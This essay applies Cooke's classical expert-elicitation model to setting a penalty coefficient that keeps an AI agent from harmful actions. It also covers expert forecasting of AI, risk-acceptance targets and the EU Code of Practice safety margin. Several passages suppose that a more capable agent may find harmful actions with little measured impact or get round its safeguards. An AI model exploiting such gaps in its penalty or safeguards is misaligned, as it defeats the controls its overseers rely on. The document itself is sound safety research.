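In the 1980s, Roger Cooke developed a way of testing experts that is now known as the classical model. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain it in *Expert Elicitation*. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives a median and a range that she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value, with a 5% chance that it lies below the range and a 5% chance that it lies above. She does the same for calibration questions from her own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

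If an expert's ranges are accurate, about one true answer in ten should fall outside them. Such an expert has a 7% chance of missing at least three answers out of ten, a 1% chance of missing at least four, and a 0.2% chance of missing at least five. The full method also checks how often the true answers fall above and below her medians, and uses the resulting probability as her accuracy score.

An expert could score well for accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst multiplies the accuracy score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. Accuracy still dominates, because accuracy scores often differ between experts by a factor of thousands, while narrowness scores differ by a factor of about three. Suppose one expert scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for narrowness, and another scores 0.01 and 3. The products are 0.5 and 0.03, so the first expert gets about 94% of the weight. Experts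 below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst then uses the weights to average the remaining experts' probability distributions.

Testing experts is worthwhile, because Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate. It is less clear that weighting experts by their test results helps a designer who mainly fears surprises. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) compared weighted panels with simple averages. The weighted panels did better in 32 of the 33 studies on the questions used to set the weights, and in 26 on questions held back for testing. But on the held-back questions their advantage came from narrower ranges, and they were less accurate than the simple average. For choosing a safety margin, ranges that are too narrow are more dangerous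 than ranges that are too wide.

Cooke's list of uses, *SEJ applications* (2022), includes seven nuclear reports from a joint European and American project and 31 studies of natural hazards. Engineers assessing earthquake risk at US nuclear sites usually follow a different procedure, described in *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018). In this procedure, experts challenge one another's views in workshops, and the organisers try to represent the full range of informed opinion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* draws on the same procedure and leaves advice on weighting experts for future work.

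### From estimates to a coefficient

A designer could use a panel's estimates of the largest reward gain, B, and the smallest penalty on a harmful action, κ, to choose a penalty strength λ that satisfies λ ≥ B/κ.

The panel's median estimate is 4 for both B and κ, which gives a λ of 1. Its high estimate for B is 10 and its low estimate for κ is 2, which gives a λ of 5. The ratio between the two values of λ acts as a safety factor of 5 against the experts' ignorance, the product of a factor of 2.5 for B and 2 for κ.

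If 10 and 2 are the ends of 90% ranges, and the logarithms of B and κ follow normal curves, the chance that each λ is below B/κ is:

| λ | B and κ vary independently | High B always comes with low κ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 16% | 24% |
| 3 | 6% | 13% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% |

A designer who uses the medians is tossing a coin. The right-hand column is probably closer to the truth, since a more capable agent may find both larger rewards and harmful actions with less measured impact. (These aren't probabilities of catastrophe, since an agent that fails the condition may still do no harm.)

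Now suppose the agent's most useful harmless plan earns 3 and has an impact of 1. The plan is worth doing only while λ is below 3, so the agent carries it out at λ = 1 but not at λ = 5. The experts know too little for the designer to have both a useful agent and the margin she wants, unless she caps the reward so that B is at most 4. With κ at its low estimate of 2, λ then needs to be only 2, and the agent still carries out the plan.

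Averaging is a poor way to estimate κ, because κ is a minimum. Suppose nine experts put it near 4, and a tenth has thought of a harmful action with an impact of only 0.1. A simple average gives the tenth expert's estimate a tenth of the weight, and Cooke's method might give it none if she did badly on the calibration questions. But if the designer confirms the figure and B is 4, λ has to be at least 40, whatever the other nine believe. The designer should therefore ask the panel for examples of harmful actions as well as estimates of κ.

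Researchers have already run panels of this kind on AI and cybercrime. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a four-step procedure in which experts make private estimates, discuss their disagreements, and revise their estimates privately, and the organisers then combine the results without requiring agreement. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. One model of ransomware attacks had ten unknown factors at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates.

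*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) linked experts' risk estimates to test results. Experts saw the hardest task an imaginary AI model could solve in a cybersecurity test, and estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would successfully develop and deploy malware. They then did the same for harder tasks. A designer could use the same format to ask experts how κ would fall as her agent became more capable, which no theory yet predicts.

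### How well experts have forecast AI

Experts have tended to expect too little of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 in which experts forecast the best score any AI system would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

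That test was small, as a comment on the institute's post shows. GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems, and earlier models had solved three between them. A model able to solve 14% of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 right about 5% of the time, so this result alone can't rule out luck. But the Forecasting Research Institute had already found that both experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting other events, underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

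If experts also underestimate how capable a designer's agent will become, they will probably put B too low or κ too high, and her λ will be too small. But we can't tell from a result of 33% instead of 14% whether κ is wrong by a factor of two or of fifty.

AI benchmarks are convenient calibration questions because their answers arrive within months, but those answers are related. If AI progresses faster than everyone expected, an expert will be wrong about coding, mathematics and reading at the same time. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, showed that this can badly distort Cooke's accuracy score, which assumes that the questions are independent. In simulations, a threshold meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real studies, 18 to 21 related questions provided only as much information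 as 11 to 13 independent ones.

Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve this. According to Calleo, if the answers to every pair of questions have a correlation of at least 0.25 after allowing for what the expert knew, no number of questions gives more information than about 15 independent ones. The four missed benchmarks may therefore be closer to one surprise than to four. This makes them weaker evidence of bad forecasting than they seem, but it also means that a single surprise could again make good forecasters all wrong together.

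No calibration question can be about an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. Colson and Cooke relay a test of when expert judgement is appropriate. The ideal question is something like how poisonous a new substance is to people, which scientists could measure in principle and for which they have related measurements in animals. The worst is something like how a god will behave. Estimating κ is reasonably close to the poison question, because testers can find harmful actions in a simulator and calculate the penalty on each. A designer could ask experts to predict the smallest penalty that testers will find in the next month, then score the predictions. There are no comparable measurements for the probability that an agent will kill millions of people. An expert who puts it at one in a million could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still score well on 20 calibration questions.

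### Deciding how much risk to accept

Even with perfect estimates, the designer would still need a target. AI companies mostly avoid stating one as a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they usually set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that trigger extra protections. Many also judge a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, six large companies indicate that they consider their competitors' models when they do this. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last one on the market, ten releases can raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level, even if every model meets the standard.

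A review of company policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), criticises one company for promising to bring risk to an "acceptable" level without defining that level. It recommends that companies state the maximum risk they will accept, giving both its probability and its severity. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that updated policies still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

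One way to choose the number is to weigh costs against benefits. Suppose an agent's work is worth £10 million a year at λ = 1, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster. At λ = 2, the work is worth £8 million and the chance is 1 in 10,000. If the disaster would cost £1 billion, the expected losses are £1 million and £100,000, so λ = 1 is better, with a net value of £9 million against £7.9 million. If it would cost £10 billion, the net value is zero at λ = 1 and £7 million at λ = 2. λ = 2 is the better choice if the disaster would cost more than about £2.2 billion.

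The best argument for this method is that caution also does harm. If the agent designs medicines, a larger λ may delay a medicine, and some patients may die waiting for it. A designer who counts only the disasters she prevents will miss those deaths, and she may spend heavily to remove a tiny risk while cheaper ways of saving lives go unused. Companies can measure how often deleted files and similar mistakes occur and how much they cost, so it is hard to think of a better method for those cases.

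For catastrophes, the calculation depends on a probability that nobody can check. If experts' estimates for λ = 1 range from one in a million to one in 100, the expected loss from a £10 billion disaster ranges from £10,000 to £100 million. If the estimates are averaged, the highest ones almost entirely determine the result. There is also no agreed monetary value for human extinction.

A precautionary designer would limit the probability of an irreversible disaster before she considered any benefits. With a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, she would choose λ = 2 however bad the disaster would be. She would also require the highest credible estimate of the probability, not just the average, to fall within the limit. If that estimate were 1 in 2,000 at λ = 2, the developer would have to raise λ again or find better evidence before using the agent. The argument for this approach is that people can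 usually recover from a delay and use the agent later, but they can't undo the disaster.

A limit avoids the crude precaution that would forbid everything, but someone still has to choose the limit, and checking it requires the same doubtful probabilities. The limit may also keep a safe agent out of use for a very long time. By the rule of three, confirming a rate of 1 in 5,000 a year would take 15,000 years of operation without a disaster, added up across all independent copies.

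Precaution still seems the better rule for catastrophes, because its errors are at least ones that people can correct, but it doesn't have to apply to other harms. Overman and Bayati's version of the condition gives a λ that rules out only harms above a chosen size. A designer could use precaution to set that λ as a minimum, then raise it only while preventing smaller harms is worth more than the work lost. Experts can estimate what would be lost under each limit, but they have no special authority to choose the limit for the people who would bear the risk.

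### The margin in the EU's Code of Practice

AI companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) promise, in its safety chapter, to release a model only if its large-scale risks are acceptable with a safety margin included. The Commission released the voluntary code on 10 July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET.

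The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" and to allow for uncertainty about the risk, the assessment and the protections. A model may become more capable after its assessment, testers may fail to bring out everything it can do, and someone may get round its safeguards. The measure that requires the margin gives no size, unit or formula for it. The company chooses the margin and must report the details to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market.

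The code also mentions the Precautionary Principle, for risks that science can't yet fully assess. But the only guidance there is that companies should take trends in AI development and use into account when they identify risks, which doesn't help them choose a margin.

It also lets companies express risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", which can't be divided by a number such as five. The capability levels that companies set have to be measurable, so a margin there could be a number. For example, a company might add protections when a model can complete tasks a certain fraction as long as those at the dangerous level. If the length of the tasks that models can complete kept doubling every four months, that fraction would have to be about an eighth for one assessment to cover a year of new models.

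Leaving the size of the margin open was reasonable, since the code covers very different risks and nobody in 2025 could have justified one number for all of them. But a company can then satisfy the wording with a margin it finds convenient, unless the AI Office asks how each part was estimated. The designer in the example could answer that her 5 comes from 2.5 for B and 2 for κ. She would have no estimate for safeguards that an agent might get round, because she never asked her experts about them.
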